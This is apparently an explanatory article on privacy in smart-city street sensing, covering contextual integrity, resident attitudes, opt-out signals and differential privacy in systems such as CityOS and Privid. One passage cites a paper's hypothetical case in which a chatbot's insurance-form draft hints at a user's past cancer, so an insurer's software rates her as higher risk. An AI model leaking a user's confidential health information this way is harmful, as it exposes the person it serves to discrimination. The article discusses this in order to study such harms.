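Someone has to decide which norms go into the software. *Crowdsourcing Verifiable Contextual Integrity Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) proposed asking many people which data flows they find acceptable and encoding the majority's answers as rules that a program can check. Surveys can show what people expect, but the operator may have helped create those expectations.

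Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, object that a theory based on norms cannot be used to criticise an established practice, even when new technology makes it more harmful. They give the example of people who posted photographs online before software could turn those photographs into fake pornography. Similarly, many people got used to street cameras when a guard had to watch the screens, but the same cameras may now recognise faces.

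The objection has a good answer in the case of cameras, because accepting footage that a guard might look at is not the same as accepting an automatic record of who walked past. The information type has changed, so the old norm does not cover the new flow. The objection is stronger where face recognition itself has been running for ten years. Nissenbaum answers that even an established norm must pass the three comparisons, which may expose what she calls "the tyranny of convention". That works only if somebody makes the comparisons, and an operator that likes the current norm has little reason to. SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* describes research on how software should adapt when norms drift. Software that automatically adopted whatever people had come to expect would make the problem worse, because it would relax its rules as they got used to being watched.

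One remedy is a minimum standard that no local norm can override. Roemmich, Schaub and Martin propose one in *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025). Their standard uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a life with dignity requires, including bodily health and affiliation with other people. Under this standard, a data flow is unjust if it pushes anyone below the minimum for any capability, and a gain in one cannot make up for a loss in another. A city therefore could not use a drop in robberies to justify a face search that drove people out of political life. The city would still have to decide where each minimum lies.

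An operator can also deliberately shape what people expect, or use misleading cues, until a questionable data flow looks normal. The computer scientist Noah Apthorpe called this "context gaming" in a June 2026 talk, summarised in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026). For example, a city might install cameras as "smart street lighting", publish harmless traffic counts and wait a year before giving the police access to the cameras.

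Apthorpe also proposes testing data practices for data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that personal data should be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. Giving the cameras a friendly name does not help an operator pass this test, because the operator has to show that it needs the data. An operator can still get around the test by stating its purpose so broadly that almost any data counts as necessary. Apthorpe argues that the two tests mostly fail in different ways, so each can catch problems that the other misses.

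The crossing camera's hourly count is acceptable under contextual integrity because only a number leaves the camera office. Data minimisation also raises the question of why the city needs video, since an infrared beam could count people nearly as well. If the insurer's stated purpose is to price insurance by how people drive, it needs plates and speeds, so data minimisation alone might allow the sale. The sale still violates contextual integrity because of who is buying the data and on what terms.

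Apthorpe's own cases, age checks on the chat platform Discord and Meta's use of AI to personalise advertising, also showed that the two tests can give different results. But an operator could get round both by advertising its cameras as a safety scheme and giving their purpose as "public safety", which is broad enough to justify nearly any recording. The two tests therefore work best together when someone other than the operator defines the purpose narrowly.

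People may also go along with a data flow because they see no alternative. Chanenson and Chetty interviewed 19 American high school students about the software their schools required. Most were comfortable with schools collecting academic data, and many assumed that anything the school had chosen was safe, but about half were uneasy about tools that monitored their devices and behaviour. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that the students' apparent acceptance may partly have been compliance, since they had to use the software.

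Similarly, pedestrians' continued use of a street with cameras is weak evidence of whether they approve. Asking them what would be appropriate may be more informative. In a survey of 598 people by Shore Ingber and Andalibi, those who felt more resigned about their data rated flows of AI-generated conclusions about people as less appropriate, which the researchers had not expected. Resigned people can evidently still say that something is wrong. However, the survey did not ask about street cameras, and resignation might affect answers about them differently.

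### Inferred and combined data

Norms work only for information that people understand. Nissenbaum uses the term "data primitives" for raw readings that mean nothing to most people, such as the signal from a motion detector. She describes a manufacturer of smart lighting and heating who insisted that there was no privacy to design for because the system recorded only temperature, light and motion. Yet such readings can show where people are in a building. The Wi-Fi reports used to identify walkers in Karlsruhe are similar. They are compressed descriptions of a radio signal, and hardly anyone has an opinion about who should receive them. Nissenbaum concedes that contextual integrity offers no ready answer for such data.

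Contextual integrity does better with inferences that people can understand. Nissenbaum holds that a conclusion needs its own norm, whatever the norms for the data behind it, so Gajavalli and colleagues go too far when they say that the theory leaves out inferred information altogether. A shop that works out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant holds information about a pregnancy, and having obtained the list of purchases properly does not settle what it may do with that information. Nissenbaum compares this to a bomb made from fertiliser and fuel, which nobody would defend on the grounds that each ingredient is harmless. Concern about the product can also justify limits on the ingredients, as when the US government proposed registering buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate.

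When a company sees a car outside a dialysis clinic three mornings a week and infers that the driver has kidney disease, the company becomes the sender, the information type is a diagnosis, and the norms for health information apply.

Combining data is harder to control when several organisations are involved and none of them sees the whole chain. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) calls a harm "compositional" when each step is lawful, every step is necessary for the harm, and the chain as a whole breaks the norms of the setting where the information began. In the paper's example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to declare the illness to an insurer. She tells a chatbot that she fears the cancer will return, and later asks the same chatbot to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital visits and a "health-related"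 career break, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk.

The norms for the crossing camera would not catch such a chain, because the software checks one message at a time. Nissenbaum and three colleagues have worked on a possible remedy, making rules depend on where data came from as well as what it is about. A city could then ban the use of anything derived from its street cameras in setting insurance prices, without having to predict every inference. Each company along the chain would have to preserve the record of origin, but a company that profits from the data might prefer to discard that record.

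Gajavalli and colleagues would start from the harm instead. They asked 400 students about AI systems that predict who will drop out of a course or who should get a job. The students expected demographic data to lead to stereotyping and discrimination, even though they did not see it as especially private. A rule against discriminatory uses would apply whether an operator had collected a trait or inferred it. But it would give less protection to someone whose movements an operator had recorded for years without yet acting on them.

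Nissenbaum would put the burden of proof on whoever processes the data, and that burden would cover harm to people the system wrongly flags. An operator that wanted to add radar to its cameras would therefore have to find out first what the two could reveal together.

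## What residents understand, accept and can refuse

A rule based on what people find appropriate depends on knowing what they think. Asking them is difficult because many have never heard of the sensors and few believe they could refuse. Researchers have used surveys about hypothetical data flows, long interviews, and experiments in which people encounter real sensors.

### Surveys about imagined data flows

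In a vignette survey, respondents rate a short written scene, and researchers vary its details one at a time. Half of the respondents might read that a camera at a crossing sends number plates to the police, and the other half that it sends them to an insurer. If the researchers assign the two versions at random, any difference in the average ratings beyond chance must come from the recipient. The method suits contextual integrity because researchers can vary each of the theory's five parameters separately. But the number of scenes grows quickly, since four recipients, three types of information and three transmission principles already make 36.

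*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China about camera glasses, which look like ordinary glasses and can record without an obvious gesture. Of these, 232 wore such glasses or might wear them, and 293 answered as bystanders. They responded to six scenes that differed in place and in whether the people there knew each other. Bystanders wanted more say before being recorded, and more control over the recordings, than wearers were willing to give them. The gap was wider in sensitive settings, where 65–90% of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves.

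People's ratings of a sensing technology can depend on its setting and purpose, which a general question would miss. Todt and colleagues describe a study by Windl and others, who combined 14 interviews with a vignette survey of 510 people about sensing with radio waves. Few participants had known that such sensing was possible. Once they knew, they preferred it to cameras in private settings but preferred cameras for security.

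The main weakness of these surveys is that respondents rate a written description of a camera rather than one outside their own front door. The description also tells them things that a pedestrian would not know. DCU's *Balancing privacy and trust* reports that people judge video surveillance in cities generally and in their own neighbourhood separately, and that the two judgements can conflict. A national survey therefore cannot establish whether the residents of a particular street want a camera there.

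Operators can also use such findings to win public support for a system. A UT Austin policy summary on drone cameras and license plate readers advises agencies that they can increase acceptance by presenting surveillance as part of disaster response. It also warns that moving from emergency to routine use may erode trust.

### Meeting real sensors

For *The city isn't uploading me to TikTok*, Todt and colleagues built a mock station turnstile in a laboratory and fitted it with a video camera, a thermal camera, a depth camera, LiDAR, radar and Wi-Fi. In November 2024, 172 people walked through it. Beforehand, they marked which of six facts they thought each sensor could reveal: identity, gender, age, origin, hair colour and skin colour. They also rated their concern about each sensor from 1 ("not at all concerned") to 5 ("extremely concerned"). Staff pointed out the sensors to everyone. Half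 of the participants also saw live displays of the data from every sensor except the Wi-Fi, whose signals are hard to show as a simple picture. All the participants then answered the same questions again.

Researchers have identified people with all six kinds of sensor, but at the start most participants thought only the video camera and Wi-Fi could identify anyone. The 71% who thought Wi-Fi could were right, though mostly for the wrong reason, since they were thinking of people who log on to a public network. Some were unconcerned because logging on is voluntary. One relied on a VPN, which encrypts internet traffic but does not stop a router from sensing a body. The questionnaire may have encouraged this mistake, because it did not mention that Wi-Fi can sense people who carry no device.

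Before the walk, 79% of participants were at least slightly concerned about the video camera, but only 43% about LiDAR and 38% about radar. In the walking tests described earlier, LiDAR recognised people who had changed clothes more reliably than a colour camera did. Participants' concern seems to have depended more on how familiar a sensor was than on what it could reveal.

| Sensor | Average concern, before and after seeing the sensors only | Average concern, before and after seeing live displays too |
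|---|---|---|
| Video camera | 2.66 → 2.97 | 2.54 → 2.86 |
| Thermal camera | 2.04 → 2.22 | 2.11 → 2.50 |
| Depth camera | 1.95 → 2.06 | 1.97 → 2.21 |
| LiDAR | 1.93 → 2.02 | 1.95 → 1.92 |
| Radar | 1.87 → 1.93 | 1.65 → 1.33 |
| Wi-Fi | 2.45 → 2.61 | No display |

The changes for the two video and two thermal comparisons were statistically significant, as was the fall for radar among people who saw the displays. The thermal display, which showed a recognisable human figure, helped more people realise that the sensor could identify them.

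The radar display, which showed coloured dots, misled people. Afterwards, fewer participants believed that radar could reveal age or gender, although researchers have inferred both from radar data. The share who did not know how concerned to be about radar fell from 12% to 2%, so people became more certain without becoming better informed. The displays showed raw data, but the risk comes from what software can infer from it. People might learn more from a screen showing "same person as at the north entrance ten minutes ago" than from dots, but the study did not test this.

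For each sensor, most participants did not change their rating. They were 23 years old on average, and 78% had a background in IT, so the general public probably understands less than they did. Their explanations focused more on why someone would collect the data than on who would receive it. They were mostly comfortable with cities, police and researchers, and less so with private companies. They rarely mentioned cloud providers or vehicle manufacturers, which also receive such data.

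### What interviews add

Interviews show how people reason, and can reveal worries that researchers would not have thought to ask about in a questionnaire, such as the objections in Riyadh to capturing women's faces. Alsarih and colleagues spoke to eight people in Bristol and 11 in Riyadh. All of them used their city's smart technology, but three were unsure whether they lived in a smart city. Nobody could say where the data was stored. The shortest guess at how long the city kept it was five years, and several people believed the city never deleted anything. Some thought movement data was harmless because it did not reveal who they were, but it does once an operator links enough sightings.

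Participants valued consent largely because asking for it would force someone to explain what the sensors collect. Most could not remember anyone asking for theirs. "Being present is agreeing," said one person in Riyadh. They suggested asking through apps, letters, signs at the entrance to a district, or a clause in a housing contract. Several wanted to be able to withdraw later but doubted this could work with sensors built into the streets. One Riyadh participant saw no problem: "You can't refuse... but why would you?"

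The study had 19 participants, recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, so it cannot show how common any of these views is. All the Riyadh participants had full-time jobs, and only three were women, so it may have missed some of the people most affected.

### When approval counts as acceptance

Someone who says "yes" to cameras may be pleased with them or may have given up. Zorz (2026), in *Who watches the AI watching your street?*, describes a test for telling these apart. Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, devised it for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously, where he would have an independent body record and audit what leaves the system. He counts people as accepting surveillance only if three conditions hold:

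- They say that they accept it.
- Their reason is that they have benefited or have come to no harm.
- They have not changed their routes, what information they look for, what they say or which assemblies they join.

A Bristol participant who told Alsarih and colleagues, "You just have to accept it," does not meet the second condition. A woman who sincerely likes the cameras but now takes a different route home does not meet the third.

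Fujii earlier ran a trial with 11 cameras on streetlight poles, after sending notice to all 2,218 households in the area. Residents gave positive opinions, which meets the first condition. The trial did not measure whether they behaved differently, so by Fujii's standard it did not establish acceptance. The scheme may well have been popular, but notices to households do not reach people who pass through, and someone who has started avoiding the street is less likely to be there to give an opinion.

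The second condition also has a weakness, because people can report only the harm they know about. A driver whose insurer secretly bought data on her movements would honestly say that the cameras had not harmed her.

The third is hard to check because a serious effect may fall on very few people. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 residents go to a protest each year, and new cameras scare off half of them. A survey of 1,000 residents before the cameras were installed would find about 20 protesters, and one afterwards would find about ten. Although protest had halved, the drop in the surveys would fall just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Researchers would need much larger surveys or would have to recruit people who already go to protests. Tracking everyone's routes would give better data but require the surveillance whose effects they wanted to study.

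### Whether surveillance changes behaviour

Cameras affect what some people do in the street. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues pooled four decades of evaluations and found about 13% less crime in places with CCTV than in comparable places without it, with the clearest effects in car parks. This benefits people who might otherwise have been victims, but if cameras deter offenders, they may also change how other people behave.

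The best-known evidence that surveillance deters lawful behaviour comes from the internet. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism dropped abruptly after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. This is stronger evidence than a survey because page views record what people did. But the drop followed worldwide news coverage, whereas a new camera on a familiar street may go unnoticed.

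Evidence about lawful behaviour in the street is weaker. The 65–90% of bystanders in Wang and colleagues' survey were predicting what they would do about camera glasses, and people often do less than they predict. Bates, Bayerl and Akhgar (2025) warn in their systematic review, *Which Factors Affect Acceptance of Public Space Surveillance?*, that too little is known even about acceptance. Fujii told Zorz that he expected little avoidance if operators properly controlled the use of information, but he said this should be tested. He would use anonymous surveys and also count the opposite effect, which presumably includes people returning to streets they used to avoid. A city could add anonymous headcounts on streets with and without new cameras, before and after installation.

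### Signs and sensor registers

The simplest way to inform people is to make a sensor visible. Todt and colleagues recommend this as a minimum, but most people recognise a camera sign and have never seen one for LiDAR. Porto has tried a trail of signposts that introduce urban sensors, such as noise and air-quality monitors, and link to an online platform. *Embedding trust in smart cities with public sensors* (2025), by the city-government network Eurocities, reports that Eindhoven has a public register listing each sensor's location, type, owner and purpose, and that Lisbon is using one too. It gives no figures on how many residents consult the registers.

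A register is probably most useful to journalists, campaigners and councillors, who can use it to ask why a sensor is there. To be useful to a pedestrian, it would also need to show which area each sensor covers. The team running a camera experiment at Osaka University promised to publish this, along with the cameras' types and positions. People could then plan a route that avoids the cameras, if such a route exists. An entry should also say what the software infers, since "LiDAR, for pedestrian flow" would reassure the many people who think LiDAR cannot identify anyone. *CityOS* (2026) proposes that sensors tell passing phones how much privacy their owners have lost.

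City registers can miss private sensors. Wray (2022), in *Cities urged to act on private sensors in public spaces*, reports on calls for cities to pay more attention to digital billboards, shopping-centre cameras and shops that track Wi-Fi signals. A city could make registration a condition of the licences it grants. Moving cameras are harder to list. *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that pedestrians have no meaningful control over what self-driving cars collect about them. They also have no meaningful control over what a stranger's camera glasses collect.

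### Signalling a refusal to a camera

People might instead refuse by sending the camera a signal. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025), in *BLINDSPOT*, built a system for phones and smart glasses that blurs a bystander's face on request, before the device stores or sends the video. Some earlier systems needed people to register their faces in advance. BLINDSPOT avoids this by following each face from frame to frame under a temporary number, without working out whose it is. It offers three ways to signal:

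- **A hand gesture.** The bystander swipes a hand across the face from their left to their right to ask for blurring, and the other way to cancel it.
- **A light.** A small LED worn on the chest blinks an 18-bit message, including a checksum that lets the camera reject garbled signals.
- **A radio tag.** The tag sends the request by Bluetooth. It then uses ultra-wideband, a radio technology that measures distance and direction, to show the camera which face the request came from.

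In each case the software compares the distance of the signal with the distance of the face, which it estimates from the face's size on the screen. If the two distances differ by more than 10%, it ignores the request. This makes it harder for a stranger to unblur somebody else.

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou tested the system on a Google Pixel 8 Pro, with 20 attempts per person in each condition.

| | Gesture | LED | Radio tag |
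|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 3 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Success at 3 m, standing still | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Success at 10 m, standing still | Out of range | 85% | 95% |
| Success with six people moving about | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| False activations with six people moving about | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Typical delay | 0.2 seconds | 0.65 seconds | 2 seconds |

The gesture needs no equipment, but the software sometimes mistook ordinary hand movements for a request. The LED detector was less reliable in bright surroundings, and its success rate at 10 metres fell to 65% in sunlight. The tag worked best at a distance but was the slowest. At 30 frames per second, a two-second delay leaves the face exposed in about 60 frames, and one clear frame may be enough for face recognition. In a small trial, four of five participants still liked the tag best, mainly because nobody could see them using it. Some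 wanted to check the other person's screen to see that it had worked.

These results would not easily apply to a street camera. The 10-metre limit comes from the face detector, which also falls behind when more than about eight people are in view. If the software loses track of a face for over a second, it drops the temporary number, so a person who walked behind a bus would presumably have to signal again. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou acknowledge that a vision-language model might still recognise someone with a blurred face by their clothes, body shape or surroundings.

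### When opting out identifies someone

A person's refusal can be used to identify them. After the first request, BLINDSPOT links the tag's unique Bluetooth address to the face on the screen to speed up later requests. It discards the link when the face disappears, but a dishonest operator could keep it. The next camera could then recognise the tag even if it never saw the face, and one sighting at a known home address could link the person's name to every recorded sighting. Giving the tag a new random Bluetooth address at each encounter would reduce this risk, and many phones already change theirs regularly.

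The LED and the gesture send only a request, with no personal code, but both are visible, so people who use them stand out if few others do. If five people in a crowd of 50,000 wear a blinking badge, anyone looking for one of them has only five people to check. A police officer might also wonder what they have to hide. Wang and colleagues note that visible markers can compromise their users' privacy, and that a device can ignore the signals if its maker has not agreed to honour them.

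Reversing the default would solve much of this. If cameras blurred everyone except those who signalled that they wanted to appear, people who valued their privacy could do nothing and would not stand out. They would also no longer have to protect themselves, which Wang and colleagues found to be a common burden of giving bystanders control. Wang and colleagues favour automatic protection in sensitive settings. A city that only wants to count pedestrians could blur every face without affecting the count. A police force looking for a wanted man could not let him opt out with a gesture or wait for him to opt in, so residents who object to such searches need a say in whether the police may conduct them at all.

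## Keeping footage local and releasing only statistics

A city that only wants to count pedestrians can put a small computer on the pole beside the camera, count people there and delete the pictures. Engineers call this edge processing: analysing data at or near the sensor instead of sending it to a central server. It can work on modest hardware. In *Data collection from highways*, Lopes (2026) counted vehicles with small roadside computers. The software looked for anything moving against the background, without trying to recognise cars, and noted when a lane became occupied. In a field deployment it was 91% accurate, compared with 37.5% for a method that followed each moving shape using the same computing power.

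Edge processing protects people only if the device sends out little information. A camera that reads number plates on the spot and sends the police a list of them keeps its footage local but still reveals which cars passed. *A City-Scale Dataset of Traffic Flows, Travel Times, and Urban Context* (2026) draws on plate readers that replace each number with a code called a hash. The codes hide the numbers but still allow someone to follow a car from camera to camera, so the researchers reduced the readings to hourly statistics on the traffic between pairs of cameras.

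Exact totals can reveal one person's movements. Suppose one website reports that 62 people used a crossing between 22:00 and 23:00, and another reports 61 between 22:00 and 22:59. The difference shows that exactly one person crossed in the last minute, and a neighbour may know who. Withholding small totals would not prevent this, because neither total is small.

*CityOS*, which researchers at Columbia and Rutgers universities described in May 2026, combines local processing with a defence against this kind of subtraction. It works like an operating system for street sensors. At each junction, a computer called a node sits between the sensors and the applications that use them. The designers took a lesson from the web, where browsers gave advertisers no privacy-preserving way to measure whether their adverts worked. Advertisers tracked people with cookies instead, and this has been hard to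 undo.

A road-safety group might want to use junction cameras to warn people about approaching cars, publish hourly counts and study how people move between neighbourhoods. *CityOS* treats these jobs as three separate levels instead of taking the easiest approach, which would be to send all the video to a server, keep it and use it for everything. It restricts the output more tightly as the data covers more time or more places. Its designers tested the prototype on recorded and simulated data.

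### Live use at one junction

Software that warns a cyclist about a lorry needs live video but no archive. *CityOS* runs such applications in containers, sealed environments with no network access or permanent storage. Each container has a maximum age of between a few seconds and a few minutes. Shortly before a container reaches that limit, the node starts another and feeds it the same video. Once the new container has processed enough video to do its job, about two seconds for a collision warning, it takes over and the node destroys the old one along with its memory. No warning can therefore depend on footage older than the maximum age.

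The warnings go only to nearby devices, for example over a private 5G cell with a range of 100 to 300 metres. By default, the applications receive a box for each object, with its type and a temporary number, instead of pictures.

This level has no mathematical guarantee, and anyone nearby can record what the node sends out. The researchers simulated an hour in Midtown Manhattan, with an attacker who copied everything in the node's output store at each junction they reached. An attacker in a car visited about 147 of the 540 junctions. They captured 0.11% of all the activity at the junctions when the maximum age of stored data was 30 seconds, and 0.95% when it was five minutes. A device left in Times Square captured about 0.1% in either case.

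These percentages are reassuring about tracking across a city but not about monitoring a single address. A recorder hidden outside a clinic would collect the boxes for everyone who came to that corner all day, whatever the age limit. The simulation also left out large-scale collection, such as a popular app that could gather the broadcasts through a huge number of phones. *CityOS* relies largely on regulation to prevent that.

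Replacing containers also takes computing power. On a desktop graphics card, the system dropped almost no frames as long as each container lasted at least ten seconds. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that a city might install at a junction, it dropped about 17% of frames and processed roughly 25 per second instead of 30. These losses hardly matter for finding a parking space, but they could matter for a collision warning if several dropped frames came in a row.

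### What differential privacy promises

Hourly counts need stronger protection because they leave the junction and people can keep them forever. *CityOS* uses differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a published result. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that are identical except that one person is missing from one of them. Let M be a program that adds random noise and publishes a result. M is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

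Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's presence cannot make any result more than e^ε times as likely. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain woman used a crossing at midnight. After seeing a count published at ε = 0.1, it could raise its estimate to 11% at most. At ε = 1 the limit is 23%, and at ε = 5 it is 94%. The insurer would usually learn less than these limits allow.

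The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the result by. If each pedestrian adds at most one to a count, its sensitivity is 1. A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes small values more likely than large ones. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. With a sensitivity of 1 and ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a true count of 80 would usually be reported as a number between 78 and 82.

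Privacy losses from separate releases add up, a property called composition. If two counts at ε = 0.5 include the same woman, her total privacy loss is at most ε = 1. A privacy budget caps this total, and once the system reaches the cap, it must stop answering new questions about the same data. It can still repeat or rearrange old answers without adding to the total, because they reveal nothing new.

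It is easy to miscount how much of a privacy budget has been spent. In *BR-MoE*, Rezaei (2026) describes a so far untested system that would turn traffic video into short texts based on noisy numbers. Rezaei warns that an operator cannot give each recipient a separate budget and present it as the limit on privacy loss, because recipients may compare their answers. Restarting the server does not restore the budget, since people still have what it published before.

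### Counting people without knowing who they are

Differential privacy was designed for tables in which each row belongs to one person. In a hospital's patient count, for example, removing one patient changes the total by one. Street camera footage isn't divided by person, so the software may count a man again after he walks behind a bus and comes out the other side. To reliably count him only once, it would have to recognise him, which the system is supposed to avoid. An unfamiliar neural network makes the problem worse, because one person in an unusual coat might change its output in ways nobody predicted.

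*Privid* (Cangialosi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) bases protection on how long people are visible instead of who they are. The operator chooses a limit, such as one appearance of up to 30 seconds. The system protects everything that stays within that limit, including the bags and ways of walking that face blurring leaves visible.

The system cuts the video into short chunks and runs the counting software on each one separately, without carrying information between them. A person can then affect only the chunks in which she appears. If each chunk lasts five seconds, a person visible for 30 seconds can appear in up to seven chunks, because she may enter the frame partway through one. If each chunk can report at most ten people, she can change the total by at most 7 × 10 = 70. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 99.

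Estimating the longest visit is much easier than finding everyone. The preprint *Privid* (2021) reports that detection software missed 76% of the people and vehicles in one busy street scene. The software still estimated the longest visit at 354 seconds, a safe overestimate of the true 270. The operator can also mask a bench or a parking space so that someone sitting there for an hour doesn't force the system to add noise for everyone.

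Cangialosi and colleagues found that the system increased error by 1–21% compared with the same analysis without privacy protection. The least accurate result in the preprint, at 79%, was a 12-hour count of people walking towards a campus. The privacy guarantee is weaker for people who come back often. If the operator sets the limit at two appearances, a resident who passes twice a day has full protection for any one day, but ε is seven times as large for the question of whether she appeared at all that week, and a larger ε means weaker protection.

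*CityOS* lets the operator choose between two modes. The untrusted mode follows *Privid* and accepts counting software from anyone, but sets the sensitivity as if one person could be responsible for the whole count. If the software is allowed to count up to 100, the sensitivity is 100. The trusted mode accepts only queries that the node's own detection and tracking software can process. That software assigns each person a temporary ID and deletes the IDs after a few minutes. If the tracking were perfect, the sensitivity would be 1. But the software sometimes loses track of people and assigns them new IDs, so the designers assume that one person can add up to 9 to the count.

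The table applies both modes to one hour in which 80 cyclists pass, with a single release at ε = 1.

| | Untrusted mode | Trusted mode |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one person can change the count | 100 | 9 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 100 × √2 ≈ 141 | 9 × √2 ≈ 12.7 |
| Range of the published count, 95% of the time | −220 to 380 | 53 to 107 |

In untrusted mode, the typical noise is larger than the highest count the software may report, so one hour's figure is useless. Averaging 100 such hours would reduce the standard deviation to about 14, which could be low enough to reveal a long-term trend. In trusted mode, one hour's figure is accurate enough to tell a busy crossing from a quiet one.

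The bound of 9 was measured rather than proven. The researchers ran their tracker on four standard test videos from fixed cameras, showing 191 people. It gave 56.5% of them a single number, 95% five or fewer, and no one more than nine. The videos last only 17–35 seconds, and the researchers acknowledge that longer ones might produce more errors. A node tracks people for minutes at a time and would also have to work in rain, darkness and crowds. If it gave one man 18 numbers, his real ε would be 2 instead of 1. For someone with only one number, it would be about 0.11. An appendix to *CityOS* gives the bound as 5, but the reported errors fit a bound of 9.

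The untrusted mode has the stronger mathematics, but its guarantee requires that software processing one period of video has no information about earlier periods. An attacker might break this condition with a dishonest application that recognises someone and sends a signal to an accomplice's device in view of the camera. If the device then displayed a pattern, the camera would pass it to the next container, along with the information that the person had been seen. The designers would ban this by policy. The trusted mode does not have this weakness, because applications cannot supply their own counts.

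### A new count every hour

Each count in the table carries a privacy loss of 1, but a traffic dashboard keeps publishing new ones. Suppose a city wants a running total of everyone who has used a crossing, updated every minute for a year. Each person crosses once and adds one to the count, and the city wants to limit each person's total privacy loss to 1.

If the city adds fresh noise to every running total, someone who crosses in the first minute is included in all 525,600 of them. Each total can then use only a tiny share of her privacy budget, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 743,000. The city could instead publish a separate count for every minute and let readers add them up. She then appears in only one count, so its noise can be small, but a total for the year includes the noise from all 525,600 counts, which has a combined standard deviation of about 1,025.

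The binary-tree method does better by also publishing counts for longer blocks. For eight minutes, it publishes a count for each minute, each pair of minutes, each half and the whole period. To find the total for the first seven minutes, a reader adds the counts for minutes 1–4, minutes 5–6 and minute 7. That total contains three pieces of noise instead of seven. But every person appears in four published counts, so each count can use only a quarter of the budget and needs four times the noise.

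Over eight minutes, this method is less accurate than adding up separate counts, but over a year it is more accurate. Over a year, each person appears in at most 20 counts, a reader needs at most 19 of the counts to find a running total, and the standard deviation stays below about 124.

There is little room to improve on this. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that no method satisfying the pure form of differential privacy defined above can reduce the worst expected error by more than a constant factor. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) proves the same for further measures of error and weaker forms of privacy. Both results hold even if the program sees all the data in advance. The standard version of the problem assumes that each person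 contributes to at most one event, but a commuter may use the same crossing twice a day.

*CityOS* has an extra difficulty because it deletes exact totals on a schedule, probably every few days, instead of keeping them for a year, and then starts a new tree. An overlapping container publishes one extra noisy count to connect the old tree to the new one. With 64 hourly counts in each tree, a person could appear in eight published numbers. To keep her total privacy loss at 1, each number would need eight times the noise of a single release. In trusted mode, that raises the standard deviation from 12.7 to about 102.

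In their own test, the researchers used a more accurate method related to the tree on 30 days of cyclist counts from New York's Williamsburg Bridge. In trusted mode at ε = 1, the typical error was roughly 277% of the true count for hourly counts, 29% for six-hour counts and 8% for 12-hour counts. In untrusted mode, even the six-hour error was roughly 321%.

The hourly result probably looks so bad partly because very few people cycle across the bridge at night, which makes any error large in relative terms. Still, *CityOS* uses an hourly dashboard as its example to explain this level. A planner deciding where to build a cycle lane can wait half a day for a good number, but that number would be of little use to a traffic controller who needs to know how busy a road has been in the past hour.

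### A running total on the phone

Each node tracks how much privacy people could lose through its counts, but only at its own junction. To let people see their total loss across junctions, it broadcasts the maximum loss for anyone present in the current few minutes. This figure covers every count that will use data from those minutes, including counts published later. A phone with the *CityOS* app records each loss once and adds it to the losses from other junctions. Every phone receives the same message, so the node does not need to identify the phones' owners.

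If a woman passes 20 junctions in a day and each adds 1 to her privacy loss, her total is 20. Under the formula, her presence could then make some combination of results up to 485 million times as likely. A limit that high gives her no real protection against someone who combines all the counts. She is still protected against someone who sees only one junction's counts, and few people would have reason to attempt the combined attack.

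At this level she can watch her total rise, but the nodes do not adjust to anyone's personal total, so her only option is to take another route. Someone without the app loses just as much without knowing it.

### Citywide figures from people's own phones

Phones have real control over citywide statistics because they supply the data. Such statistics would be useful to New York's subway operator, which does not know which routes passengers take because they tap in but not out. Under *CityOS*, a node at the entrance would prompt nearby phones to store the station and time, and another at the exit would request a report. Each phone would send its report encrypted, and a secure aggregation service would combine the reports without revealing individual trips.

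Each phone has a privacy budget for a set period, such as a week. Once that runs out, the phone sends encrypted blanks, so outsiders cannot tell that it has stopped contributing. The method borrows from a proposed web standard for measuring adverts. *CityOS* so far argues only informally that the standard's privacy guarantee also holds in streets and stations.

The researchers tested accuracy using smart-card records of 29.2 million trips by 4.97 million people on the Hangzhou metro in China. They calculated what the statistics would have been if every passenger had carried a participating phone. Each report used a privacy budget of 0.5.

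| Weekly budget per phone | Trips it can report | Error in weekly figures | Error in daily figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.020 | 0.028 |

Most of the error in the weekly figures comes from missing trips, not noise. A commuter with a budget of 1 uses it up on Monday, so their trips for the rest of the week are missing. A transport planner relying on these figures would underestimate use of the routes that regular passengers need most. A budget of 5 fixes much of this, since 93% of passengers made no more than ten trips a week. Hourly figures had an error of 0.32 even with no limit on the budget, because there were only about nine trips for each pair of stations.

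A weekly budget of 5 allows a factor of 148 across everything a phone reports in a week, but only about 1.6 for a single trip. The statistics therefore reveal little about whether someone visited a particular station on Tuesday. They could reveal more about a habit, such as going to the same hospital every day.

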